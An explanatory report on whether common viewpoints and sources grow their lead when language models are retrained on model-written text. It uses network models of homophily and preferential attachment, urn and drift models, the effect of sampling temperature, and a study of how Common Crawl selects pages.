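# Do dominant sources and viewpoints reinforce themselves when language models train on model-written text?

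## What are homophily and cumulative advantage, and what is being claimed?

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text. Most of that text comes from the web, where some sources and opinions appear far more often than others. A news agency's report can appear in hundreds of newspapers, while a post on a local blog may appear only there. People now publish text written by language models, and developers train newer models partly on such text. The question is whether common sources and viewpoints become more common with each round of publishing and training, simply because they were common before.

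Sociologists and physicists have studied a similar question in networks for decades. A network consists of nodes (people, scientific papers, web pages) and the links between them. Similar nodes often link to each other more than chance would predict, a tendency called homophily. Well-connected nodes often gain new links faster than others, which is an example of cumulative advantage. Together they can keep a small group out of view. It is much less clear whether anything similar happens to text, and no established theory covers the whole process by which web pages shape a model and the model's output returns to the web.

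### Homophily

Homophily means that contact happens more often between similar people than between dissimilar people, as McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) define it in *Birds of a Feather*, their review of the research. Some of this pattern results from the makeup of the group. In a class where 80% of the pupils are white, a white pupil who picked friends at random would still end up with mostly white friends. McPherson and colleagues call this part baseline homophily and anything beyond it inbreeding homophily. Inbreeding homophily can be large. In one study they review, third-graders had only two thirds of the cross-race friendships that chance would produce, and by middle school the figure had dropped to a tenth.

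Group sizes alone produce some links between similar people (or pages), so only the excess over chance is evidence of how they link. Even that excess doesn't prove a preference, because neighbourhoods, clubs and workplaces bring similar people together before they choose their contacts. Similarly, two websites with the same political outlook may link to each other because they cover the same events. McPherson and colleagues also separate similarity of status, such as age or occupation, from similarity of values, attitudes and beliefs. The second kind is closest to what "viewpoint" means for a body of text.

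### Cumulative advantage and preferential attachment

Cumulative advantage is any process in which having more raises the chance of gaining more later. *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, described it among scientists, drawing on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly said that when a famous and an unknown scientist wrote a paper together, or made the same discovery separately, the famous one got most of the credit. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which people who have much are given more and people who have little lose even that. Cumulative advantage is also called "rich-get-richer."

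In a later case, the biologists Lewontin and Hubby published joint research as two papers, back to back in the same journal. Merton reports in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) that other scientists had cited the paper describing the method about 310 times and the one giving the results about 525 times. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the gap to Lewontin's greater fame among the journal's readers. That may well be right, but readers may simply have had more use for the results. It is often hard in this field to separate a real difference in usefulness from an advantage that feeds on itself. Merton also warned against assuming that such gaps widen forever, writing that they do so only "until dampened by countervailing processes".

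The historian of science Derek de Solla Price gave the idea a mathematical form in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), starting from a model of drawing coloured balls from an urn. In his version, a paper that has been cited often is more likely to be cited again than one that has been cited rarely. Price made one change to the biblical version, which is that a paper gains from being cited but loses nothing when it goes uncited.

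Preferential attachment is the network form of this rule. The physicists Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), gave it the formulation that most later work uses, although *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) traces its central ingredient back to Price. The everyday example is someone who builds a new web page and links to pages that everybody already knows. In the model, new nodes arrive one at a time, and each makes *m* links to nodes already present. The probability that a given link goes to node *i* is

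$$\Pi_i = \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}$$

where $k_i$ is the number of links node *i* already has (its degree) and the sum runs over all existing nodes. If three pages have 6, 3 and 1 links, the next link goes to them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

Barabási and Albert derived that a node that entered at time $t_i$ has, on average, $m(t/t_i)^{1/2}$ links at time *t*, where *m* is the number of links each newcomer makes. If *m* = 1, then when the network reaches 10,000 nodes, the 100th node to arrive has about 10 links and the 400th has about 5. At 40,000 nodes, they have about 20 and 10. The gap has doubled, but the older node still has twice as many links as the younger one. So even in this basic model, whether the lead grows depends on whether one measures the difference or the ratio. Raddant and Karimi (2024), in *The dynamics of diversity on corporate boards*, add that a younger node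 in this model has no chance of overtaking an older one. To do so, it would need some attraction besides its links.

The result is a very unequal network, in which nodes with twice as many links are about one eighth as common. Barabási and Albert tested both ingredients and found that each mattered. When new nodes linked to existing ones at random, the long tail of very well-connected nodes disappeared. When the preference stayed but no new nodes arrived, every node eventually linked to every other. Many real networks, including the web, are similarly unequal, and *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* notes that researchers often take this inequality as evidence of preferential attachment. It is weak evidence, since differences in quality, age or subject can also lead some pages to have more links than others.

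### The two combined

Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, put homophily and preferential attachment into one model. Every node belongs to a minority or a majority, and a newcomer *j* links to an existing node *i* with probability

$$\Pi_i = \frac{h_{ij}\,k_i}{\sum_l h_{lj}\,k_l}$$

Here $k_i$ is again the degree of node *i*. The homophily between the two nodes, $h_{ij}$, equals *h* if they belong to the same group and 1 − *h* if they do not. The sum over all existing nodes *l* makes the probabilities add up to one. At *h* = 0, nodes link only to the other group, which is called complete heterophily. At *h* = 0.5, group membership makes no difference, and the model reduces to that of Barabási and Albert. At *h* = 1, nodes link only to their own group.

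Karimi and colleagues examined in detail the case where the minority makes up 20% of the nodes. Each link has two ends, and a group's share of all link ends measures how well connected the group is overall. A share proportional to the minority's size would be 20%. Under complete heterophily the minority has 50%, because every link joins one minority node to one majority node. Its share falls to 20% at *h* = 0.5, stays below 20% for values between 0.5 and 1, and returns to 20% at *h* = 1.

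The growth equation shows how large the loss is. After *t* steps the network has 2*mt* link ends. Karimi and colleagues write the minority's part of them as *Cmt*, so that its share is *C*/2, and for a minority of size *f* they find

$$C = f\left(1+\frac{hC}{hC+(1-h)(2-C)}\right) + (1-f)\,\frac{(1-h)C}{h(2-C)+(1-h)C}$$

The first *f* counts the link ends that minority newcomers bring with them. The fraction inside the bracket is the share of their links that goes to other minority nodes, and the last term counts the links that majority newcomers send to the minority. With *f* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.8, a fair share for the minority would be *C* = 0.4. Putting 0.4 into the right-hand side gives 0.347, so the minority's share falls. Repeating the substitution gives 0.331, then 0.326, and the value settles at 0.324, which is 16.2% of all link ends.

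Even that figure overstates how well the minority attracts links, because it includes the link ends that newcomers supply, 20% of which always belong to the minority. The minority gets only about 12.4% of the links that existing nodes *receive*. By the same equations, while the network grows a hundredfold, the number of links grows about 11-fold for an average majority node and about 6-fold for an average minority node.

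Moderate homophily hurts a minority because the minority sends more links to the majority than it gets back, whereas under complete separation (*h* = 1) no links cross between the groups. Suppose the minority still holds its fair share of link ends, 20%. At *h* = 0.8, a minority newcomer favours its own group four to one, but the majority has four times as many link ends, so half of the newcomer's links go to the majority. A majority newcomer favours its own group just as strongly, and that group is also the larger one, so fewer than 6% of its links go to the minority.

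| Homophily *h* | Links from minority newcomers to the majority, % of all new links | Links from majority newcomers to the minority, % of all new links | Minority's final share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 16 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4.7 | 16.2% |
| 0.9 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 17.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

The two middle columns give the traffic when the minority still holds 20%. Separation also has a drawback. In simulations by Karimi and colleagues, information took longer to pass between the groups as *h* approached 1, and at *h* = 1 it never arrived.

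Real networks fit the model reasonably well. Among 1,853 physics papers on two neighbouring topics, the smaller topic made up 37% of the papers. Homophily was very strong (0.8 in the smaller group and 1.0 in the larger), and the smaller topic was badly under-represented among the best-connected papers. In a large co-authorship network of computer scientists, 22% were women. Homophily was only about 0.57, and women were slightly under-represented among the best-connected scientists.

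Links in this model have no direction, but a web page can link to another that doesn't link back. In *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021) built a version with directed links. They ranked the nodes with PageRank, an algorithm that scores a page by the number and scores of the pages that link to it. Minorities were under-represented at the top when the majority was homophilic and over-represented when it was heterophilic. A group that was missing from the top 5% usually stayed under-represented until the list included most of the network.

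In the worked example, the minority's share falls from 20% to 16.2% and stays there. Homophily and preferential attachment together can thus produce a disadvantage that lasts without growing. Anyone who applies the comparison to language models has to specify whether they mean a stable disadvantage or a growing one.

### How a language model gets its text and its habits

The raw material comes from crawlers, programs that follow links across the web and save what they find. Some developers use the archive of the non-profit Common Crawl, and some run their own crawlers. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 names ClaudeBot, a crawler that collects web content for possible use in training, and lists private datasets from other parties.

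Developers then discard most of the crawl, so their filters largely determine which sources a model is trained on. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the losses step by step for one model. Most of its pretraining corpus, the large body of text on which a model first learns, came from Common Crawl. The developers dropped pages whose addresses contained banned words (about 1% of the pool), cut boilerplate phrases such as "items in cart", and removed pages that a classifier did not recognise as English. The rule-based steps removed 76% of the pool and the language filter another 2.5%. Many developers also remove identical or nearly identical documents, which is called deduplication, and apply a quality filter, which scores the remaining pages and keeps the best. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the web pages used for the earlier model OLMo 2 were the top 10% of a deduplicated collection, as scored by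 a classifier. The rest of the training data was academic papers, code, mathematics and Wikipedia.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token in the corpus, where a token is a word or part of a word. The OLMo 2 models were trained on 4 to 6 trillion tokens. At each point, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. If one continuation follows a phrase 60% of the time in the corpus and another follows it 40% of the time, the best prediction gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for matching the proportions in its data.

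Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. People or automated judges then compare its answers, and developers train it towards the preferred ones. This makes the model's answers depend partly on the judges' preferences, which may differ from the proportions in the corpus.

When somebody uses the finished model, software draws each token from the list of probabilities, which is called sampling. Sampling has a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the 60% continuation comes up 60% of the time. At lower temperatures it comes up more often, and at zero, every time. Any step that makes common outputs more common than they were in the data is called sharpening.

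Finally, people publish the model's text in articles, product reviews, code and forum posts, and the next crawl collects some of it. Model-written text can also enter training data directly, without being published and crawled first. According to the system card (a safety and capability report) for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the training data included synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated for training.

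### The claim, link by link

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) states the claim in full. It argues that training data over-represent dominant languages, cultures and ideologies, that next-token prediction favours likely continuations and smooths over outliers, and that a "recursive feedback loop" then turns the imbalance into an active force. The argument is plausible, but it passes quickly over the second step, the effect of next-token prediction. As the example of the 60% continuation shows, a model that predicted perfectly and sampled at a temperature of 1 would reproduce the imbalance unchanged, so something else has to make the common answer more frequent.

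Suppose that 60% of the pages on a disputed question take one side. If that share goes from 60% to 66% to 72% in successive corpora, the lead is growing. If it stays at 60%, the lead merely lasts, which may still be unwelcome but is a different problem. The share may also go from 60% to 57% to 62% because of chance in which pages and outputs were included. Researchers call such random change drift. A share is self-reinforcing only if it rises *because* it is already large.

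The claim then breaks down into five links, each with its own condition.

1. Widely copied sources fill the corpus. For a lead to grow at this point, crawling and filtering would have to give the leading sources a larger part of the corpus than they have on the web. Filters that favour certain kinds of site could do this. Deduplication pulls the other way, since it deletes copies.
2. Repetition shapes outputs. A claim that the corpus repeats more often must become likelier in what the model writes, other things being equal. If ten copies taught a model as much as ten thousand, a lead in copies would be worth nothing.
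3. Outputs over-represent the leaders. The side with 60% of the pages must turn up in more than 60% of the answers. Low-temperature sampling and post-training are the obvious suspects.
4. Outputs return to the corpus. Enough model-written text has to survive the crawl and the filters to count beside the human-written text that is already there. People can carry it back as well: *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who adapt their language to a shared model, which may in turn be updated from what they write.
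5. The next model repeats the step. It must exaggerate again, starting from the new proportions. A jump from 60% to 70% that never happens a second time leaves a larger lead, but one that has stopped growing.

A lead can grow without being amplified at every one of these links. Repetition and the return of outputs mainly have to pass it on, but if either fails completely, the loop is broken and nothing accumulates. The amplification can come from the filters, from the way models turn data into answers, or from both, as long as it outweighs whatever reduces the lead elsewhere. Suppose the leading side has three pages for every two on the other side. If deduplication cuts that ratio by a third, the sides become equal, and a model that favours the majority will no longer favour either one.

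## When does a lead grow, and when does it merely last?

Whether a lead grows depends on how the shares in one corpus affect the text added to the next. Suppose 70% of the pages on a disputed question take one side, and a model writes another page. On average, the majority's share rises if the new page takes its side with a probability above 70%, falls if the probability is below 70%, and stays the same if it is exactly 70%. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, reviews a large family of processes that work this way, in which an urn gains coloured balls one at a time with probabilities that depend on the mix already inside. Price's account of citations started from the same kind of model. In this report, a ball is a page, its colour is a viewpoint, and a generation is one round of training a model, publishing its text and building the next corpus.

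### Old text stays: the Pólya urn

A Pólya urn might start with 7 red balls (the majority) and 3 black balls (the minority). At each step, one ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour. This resembles a web where old pages stay up while a model that reproduces its data exactly keeps adding new ones.

The first draw is red with a probability of 70%, which brings the urn to 8 red balls out of 11, or 72.7%. It is black with a probability of 30%, which brings the urn to 7 red balls out of 11, or 63.6%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average exactly 70%. The same holds at every later draw, so the expected share of red balls never changes. On average, the majority gains more balls than the minority, as in preferential attachment, but only in proportion to what it already has.

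The actual share does move, though less and less, because each new ball matters less in a fuller urn. It eventually settles, at a level that differs from run to run. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the exact result. If the urn starts with *a* red and *b* black balls, the final red share follows the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, whose density is proportional to

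$$x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1}$$

With 7 balls of one kind and 3 of another at the start, the majority's final share averages 70%. About nine runs in ten settle between 45% and 90%, and in about 9% of runs the original minority ends up above half. Economists call this "lock-in", because early luck sets the share and the share then stays where it is.

Chance matters much less in a large urn. With 700 red and 300 black balls at the start, the standard deviation of the final share drops from 14 percentage points to 1.4, and black almost never overtakes red. Proportional copying therefore preserves a lead on a subject with thousands of existing pages, but on a new subject with ten pages it can make a lead that arose by chance permanent.

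The Pólya urn also shows why a single history is poor evidence of how a lead arose. The probability of a sequence of draws doesn't depend on their order, so one run looks exactly like tosses of a biased coin whose bias was chosen once at the start from the Beta distribution. If a viewpoint settles at 80% of the pages on some subject, that record alone can't show whether early luck put it there or whether 80% of writers held that view all along. Distinguishing the two would require several separate runs from the same starting point.

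A small change to the rule removes the lock-in. In Friedman's urn, each draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and some of the other colour. Pemantle notes that even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other, the shares eventually approach one half. But this limit matters little in practice, because the urn has to grow by a factor of about $10^{150}$ to halve the expected distance from an even split.

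### New text replaces the old: Wright–Fisher drift

Now suppose that each generation discards the old corpus. Someone draws *M* balls from the urn, returning each one before the next draw, fills a new urn with copies of them, and throws the old urn away. Population geneticists use this model, called the Wright-Fisher model, for gene variants that don't affect survival. The expected share is constant again, since on average 70% of the draws from a 70% red urn are red. But the urn never gets fuller, so the random changes in the share don't shrink over time. The share keeps changing until it reaches 0% or 100%, and then stays there.

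Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, applies this model to text. Let $\mu_t$ be the share of some minority vocabulary in generation *t*, and let a batch of *M* newly generated tokens replace a fraction $\alpha$ of the corpus. If $K_t$ of the new tokens belong to the minority, then

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\mu_t + \alpha\,\frac{K_t}{M}, \qquad K_t \sim \mathrm{Bin}(M,\mu_t)$$

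The binomial distribution on the right is the one for *M* independent draws that each hit the minority with probability $\mu_t$. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{t+1}\mid\mu_t] = \mu_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\mu_{t+1}\mid\mu_t) = \frac{\alpha^2\mu_t(1-\mu_t)}{M}$$

With a minority share of 30%, a batch of 1,000 and full replacement ($\alpha = 1$), the share typically moves by about 1.4 percentage points in one generation. With a batch of a million, it moves by about 0.05 points.

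Riis also proves that a form holding *k* of *M* places eventually takes over the whole corpus with probability *k*/*M*. A form that starts at 30% takes over in 30% of runs, because the average share across runs stays at 30% and every run ends at either 0% or 100%. The replaced fraction $\alpha$ changes how long this takes but not the odds.

Drift takes an extremely long time to eliminate one of two large viewpoints. By the standard approximation for this model, a 70/30 split under full replacement lasts an average of about 1.2 × *M* generations before one viewpoint disappears, where *M* is the number of pages on the question. That is around 240 generations for 200 pages and more than a million for a million pages. Developers have trained only a handful of generations so far, so drift is a poor explanation for any rapid growth in a large viewpoint's lead.

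Rare content is much more exposed. The chance that a word with frequency *p* is missing from a batch of *M* tokens is

$$(1-p)^M$$

A word that occurs once in 100,000 tokens has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next 100,000. The chance is 0.7% for a word that occurs five times and about 0.005% for one that occurs ten times. By the same arithmetic, a viewpoint that appears on 3 pages out of 10,000 has a 5% chance of vanishing when all 10,000 are replaced once.

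Riis ran this process on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using trigram models, which predict each word by counting what followed the previous two words in the corpus. When generated text replaced the whole corpus each time, 47% of Doyle's distinct words remained after 12 generations, 45% of Austen's and 41% of Darwin's. When it replaced only a quarter of the corpus, between 83% and 86% remained. Three-word sequences disappeared faster than single words. Under full replacement, 21% survived for Doyle and about 17% for the other two authors. A model that has lost a sequence predicts from a shorter context, which many other phrases share, so its prose becomes more generic.

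Drift reduces rare words whether or not they are worth keeping. When Riis added rare misspellings to Austen's text, the process reduced them along with her rare but correct words.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested how well this account predicts what trigram models lose, with and without fresh human text in each generation. In population genetics, the counterpart of fresh text is migration, which brings back lost variants. After 12 generations on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, the corpus retained 20% of its rare words without fresh text, 49% when a tenth of each corpus was fresh, 75% with three tenths and 86% with half. The drift formula, which has no adjustable parameter, predicted these shares to within 3 percentage points in every generation and condition. The fresh tenth alone contained only 15% of the rare words. The rest of the 49% survived because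 copying preserved words between their appearances in fresh text.

### Reinforcement stronger than proportional

In both models so far, the chance of an addition equals the current share. Suppose instead that it depends on the share raised to a power $\gamma$, so that the next ball is red with probability

$$\frac{x^{\gamma}}{x^{\gamma}+(1-x)^{\gamma}}$$

where *x* is the red share. At 70/30, an exponent of 1 gives the Pólya urn's 70%. An exponent of 2 gives 84%, and an exponent of one half gives 60%.

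Ruszel and Thacker (2022), in *Positive Reinforced Generalized Time-Dependent Pólya Urns via Stochastic Approximation*, bring together the long-run results, which depend on the exponent. The colours end up equal if the exponent is below 1, but if it is above 1, a single colour's share goes to 100%, and after some point no other colour gains another ball. Ruszel and Thacker proved this winner-take-all result for any number of colours and a broad class of rules, as long as the batches of new balls do not grow exponentially. The winner in a large urn is almost always the colour that leads at the start, while in a small urn chance in the early draws can decide it.

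A lead can also grow for a while and then stop before it reaches 100%. In one of Franchini's examples, each newcomer looks at three earlier choices, follows their majority with probability *p*, and otherwise picks the other option. Above *p* = 5/6, an even split is unstable and one side pulls ahead. At *p* = 0.9, a 70% share tends to grow, but the shares settle at about 85% and 15% because one newcomer in ten picks against the majority they see.

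### Advantages that do not depend on size

A viewpoint can also take over without any benefit from being large. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied software that sends police officers to places where they have recorded crimes before. Officers can only discover crimes where they go, so the software's choices partly determine the data it receives. The paper models this as an urn in which each ball stands for an area. Drawing a ball means visiting its area, and the visit adds another ball for that area only if the officer finds a crime. If two areas have equal crime rates, this is a slowed-down Pólya urn. If the rates are 10% and 11%, then with probability 1 the software ends up sending every officer to the area with the 11% rate.

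Something similar could happen in a text corpus. Suppose a quality filter keeps 11% of the pages written in one style and 10% of those in another, and each model reproduces exactly what the filter kept. Under full replacement, the ratio of the first style to the second rises by 10% per generation, so a style that began at 30% would overtake the other in the ninth generation. The filter would favor that style whether or not it was in the majority, so its share would not be self-reinforcing. Because a chart of a growing majority would look much the same with or without self-reinforcement, it is more useful to check whether the same style or viewpoint also grows where it is in the minority.

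Riis studies a related kind of selection, the choice of what to publish. Under *descriptive* publication, people and programs publish text typical of what already exists. Under *normative* publication, they publish only what meets a standard, such as a valid proof, code that passes its tests, or a new idea. Riis proves that descriptive publication leaves a corpus with only structure that a short-context model can reproduce, while a standard that requires longer patterns can preserve them.

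In a simulation with five symbols in place of words, Riis measured how far the corpus differed from what a trigram model could reproduce. After 40 generations of descriptive publication, the gap was practically zero. With a standard, the gap settled at 2.57 bits per block of five symbols, out of a possible 4.64. But the programs that followed the standard supplied 80% of the new text, and they drew it from a target that the corpus could not alter. The simulation therefore shows that a standard can maintain the gap if it comes from outside the loop. Proof checkers and software tests are plausibly standards of this kind. For open-ended prose, Riis warns that a filter may instead reinforce existing social and editorial preferences.

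Publishing typical text does not by itself enlarge a majority. In a corpus large enough for sampling error to vanish, Riis finds a continuum of stable mixtures, so word use split 70/30 can stay at 70/30, although the longer structure of the text disappears.

### What a proof about *n*-gram models covers

These theorems describe models that count short word sequences. Riis does not claim that transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, follow the same equations, but proposes a further theorem to connect the two. It confirms that training on next-token prediction moves any model towards the proportions in its training text, as far as the model's design and the training process allow. This is a good reason to expect the average share to stay roughly constant in large models, at least before post-training.

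The results on permanent loss apply less well to neural models and to viewpoints. A basic *n*-gram model gives zero probability to any word absent from its training data, while a neural model gives some probability to new combinations. Viewpoints are also harder to lose than words, since people can express the same opinion in thousands of sentences. Le found that a small pretrained transformer kept 59% of its rare words after ten generations, where drift alone predicted 33%. This is probably because every generation started again from the same pretrained weights, which contained information from outside the loop.

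### A 70/30 split at temperature 0.7

Sampling at a low temperature is one way to make copying stronger than proportional. If a model gives the majority answer probability *x*, then sampling at temperature *T* produces it with probability

$$g(x) = \frac{x^{1/T}}{x^{1/T}+(1-x)^{1/T}}$$

This is the rule with exponent $\gamma = 1/T$. At *T* = 0.7, the exponent is about 1.43. A 70/30 split has odds of 2.33 to 1. Raised to the power 1.43, those odds become 3.35 to 1, so the larger share grows from 70% to 77%.

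If the output then replaces the corpus and the next model learns it perfectly, the same step repeats from 77%. Over successive generations, the majority's share rises from 70% to 77%, 85%, 92% and 97%. Chance plays no part in this calculation. The majority gains at each step only because it is already the majority, so its lead is self-reinforcing in the strict sense.

In the extreme case, a temperature of zero, a model always gives its likeliest answer. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors, in which nobody could tell the two apart from the photographs. A model that always gives its likeliest answer labels every new photograph "nurse," while one that samples answers in proportion to their probability labels two thirds of them "nurse" and keeps the dataset's original balance.

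Keeping the old text slows the change but doesn't prevent it. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model that adds its outputs to a growing dataset and retrains on the whole. At a temperature of 1, the expected shares stay constant if training introduces no bias. Below 1, a single output eventually dominates if the model learns its data accurately enough. Above 1, the outputs that survive become equally common. In the 70/30 example at *T* = 0.7, with the model writing all the new text, the majority's share rises to about 75% when the corpus has doubled and 87% when it has grown tenfold.

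With more than two viewpoints, one can gain share at first and still disappear later. If three viewpoints start at 40%, 35% and 25% under full replacement at the same temperature, the leader rises to 43% and then 47%. The runner-up also gains slightly for two generations, to 35.5%, because the smallest viewpoint loses share to both. The runner-up then declines and eventually disappears.

All this is an illustration, because temperature acts on tokens, not viewpoints. The difference can reverse the result. Suppose that answers on the majority side open with ten different words, at 7% each, while answers on the minority side all open with the same word, at 30%. At a temperature of 0.7, the majority's share falls from 70% to about 56%. At zero, every answer takes the minority side. Low temperature favours common wordings, which may not belong to the most common viewpoint. Preference training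 can also sharpen a model's output, and no temperature setting describes that effect.

### How much human text holds the share in place

In practice, model-written text does not replace everything. Suppose that models write a fraction *s* of each corpus and that the rest is human-written text that stays at 70/30. The majority's share then stops changing when

$$x = 0.7\,(1-s) + s\,g(x)$$

If models write 10% of each corpus, the majority's share rises from 70% and settles near 70.8%. If they write 35%, it rises from 70% to 72.5%, then 73.5%, then 73.9%, and settles near 74.1%.

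| Model-written part of each corpus | Majority's final share of the corpus | Majority's final share of the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.8% | 78.0% |
| 35% | 74.1% | 81.8% |
| 50% | 77.9% | 85.8% |
| 70% | 86.3% | 93.3% |
| 90% | 96.1% | 99.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a modest amount of model-written text, a lead grows slightly and then lasts. Nearly all of the exaggeration happens in a single step, between the corpus and the model's answers, and very little accumulates. People who read only the answers would still see a 78% majority when the corpus contains 71%. The corpus itself changes substantially only when models write half of it or more.

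Taori and Hashimoto prove a general limit of this kind. In each round, people add *m* new examples to a growing dataset and a model adds *k*. If the model's output never differs from its training data by more than $\delta$ on some measure of bias, then its expected output never differs from the original human data by more than

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

At a temperature of 0.7, sampling can raise one option's share in a two-way split by at most 7.9 percentage points in one step. If models write 35% of the new text, the factor in front of $\delta$ is 1.54, and the limit is about 12 points above the original 70%, just above the table's 81.8%. If models write 90%, the factor is 10 and the limit rules out almost nothing.

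When enough of the corpus is model-written, the outcome also depends on the starting share. In the 70/30 example, as long as *s* is smaller than *T*, the share ends up in the same place wherever it starts. With 90% model-written text at a temperature of 0.7, there are two stable outcomes. If the human majority's view starts above roughly 43% of the corpus, it rises to 96%. If it starts below that, it ends up at 12%, even though 70% of the human-written text continues to support it. A view that most human writers share could therefore remain in the minority because early model output happened to underrepresent it.

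Anchoring works similarly against a constant advantage, and it is also incomplete. Ensign and colleagues extended their policing model to include crimes that residents report themselves, which enter the data wherever the officers are. In the earlier example of two areas with crime rates of 10% and 11%, the first area has 47.6% of the crime but eventually gets no visits without residents' reports. The paper's formula gives it 37.6% of visits if reports make up a tenth of the weight in the data, and 46.4% if they make up half. A little independent information prevents the takeover, but much more is needed to bring the shares close to the true ones.

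### What to measure

For language models, the first thing to find out is whether transmission is more than proportional. One comparison between corpus and output is not enough. Suppose a viewpoint has 70% of the corpus and 77% of the answers. Size-dependent sharpening could cause that, and so could a constant advantage for that particular viewpoint. Both fit into one equation for the odds:

$$\log\frac{x_{\text{out}}}{1-x_{\text{out}}} = \gamma\,\log\frac{x_{\text{in}}}{1-x_{\text{in}}} + c$$

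Here $x_{\text{in}}$ is the viewpoint's share of the corpus and $x_{\text{out}}$ is its share of the model's answers. An exponent $\gamma$ above 1 (sharpening) means that the larger side gains share, and a positive $c$ (a constant advantage) means that this viewpoint gains share whatever its size. The two explanations imply opposite results for a corpus in which the same viewpoint has only 30%. Its share of the answers should drop to 23% if sharpening caused the increase, but rise to 38% if a constant advantage did.

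The other quantity is the strength of the anchoring, which depends on how much of each new corpus people wrote and whether they wrote it independently of the models. Every figure in the table assumes that human writing stays at 70/30. If people adopt some of what they read in models' answers and the majority's share of their own writing rises to 72%, the majority settles at 76.2% instead of 74.1% when 35% of the text is model-written.

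## Which sources fill web training data, and how much of it do models now write?

The lead that a dominant source or viewpoint has on the web affects a model only if it carries over into the training data, and that lead grows little while people still write most of the text. Researchers can check both conditions in Common Crawl, the archive behind most open training corpora. Baack (2024) reports in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that more than 80% of the tokens used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 came from Common Crawl. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also run their own crawlers, and outsiders know much less about what those crawlers collect.

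### How a crawler chooses pages

Common Crawl publishes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages roughly once a month. Its crawler picks them from a database of known addresses, which held 25 billion entries in August 2023. The addresses come from links on public pages and from sitemaps, the lists of pages that some websites publish for crawlers.

Since 2017 the choice has depended mainly on harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely the rest of the web links to a domain. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives the score of a domain *v* as

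$$H(v)=\sum_{u\neq v}\frac{1}{d(v,u)}$$

where $d(v,u)$ is the number of links on the shortest path between *v* and another domain *u*. A domain that links directly to *v* adds 1 to the score, and one that reaches it in two steps adds one half.

This score understates large differences in popularity. Suppose a million domains can reach each of two sites through at most two links. If 1,000 of them link directly to the first site, it scores 500,500. If 100,000 link directly to the second, it scores 550,000, which is only 10% higher even though it has 100 times as many direct links.

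The engineer Sebastian Nagel told Stegrell (2023), in the Common Crawl mailing list thread *Mixture of questions*, that a domain's rank determines how many of its addresses the crawler samples. The crawler also gives priority to new addresses and to pages it has not fetched for a while. A domain's gain therefore depends on a schedule that Common Crawl sets, whereas under preferential attachment it would be proportional to the domain's links.

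For the most popular sites, other limits outweigh the ranking. Common Crawl avoids overloading servers and obeys site owners who ask crawlers to stay away, as Facebook and the New York Times do. It warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its snapshots. *Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026) scored 13.9 million hosts by how often each lies on the shortest path between two others. YouTube, for example, scored among the highest but supplied only 0.013% of the pages in the December 2025 crawl.

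Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, studied an early-2024 crawl of more than 5 million hosts and found that at most other sites, the crawler had already fetched nearly every address it knew. Across the exceptions, each crawl left out an estimated tens of millions of pages that a common quality filter would probably have kept. National and regional news publishers and scholarly repositories were prominent among the sites with missing pages. British sites made up 6% of the hosts but 23% of the missing pages.

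A smaller crawl that chose hosts by centrality would be narrower. When Ostendorff simulated fetching only 10% of the pages, a crawl that started with the most central hosts covered 223 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .fr), compared with 422 for one that chose hosts at random.

Common Crawl's blog says that more central domains are crawled more heavily and have a larger presence in training data. The evidence only partly supports this. Central domains are more likely to be included, but their share of the pages is far from proportional to their links.

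Their advantage lasts. Ostendorff compared the ranking of hosts in one link graph with rankings up to 15 months later, and the correlations were between 0.85 and 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. This doesn't show whether the gaps in links widened, since a rank correlation ignores how large the gaps are.

Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, found similar persistence in the crawls themselves. They modelled the domains available to Common Crawl between 2020 and 2025 as balls in an urn, from which each crawl draws a sample. A single kind of ball could not explain the data. The model needed a permanent core of about 40% of domains, which every crawl includes, and a changing remainder. If a crawl reaches a fraction *c* of the remainder, the core's share of the domains in that crawl is

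$$\frac{0.4}{0.4+0.6\,c}$$

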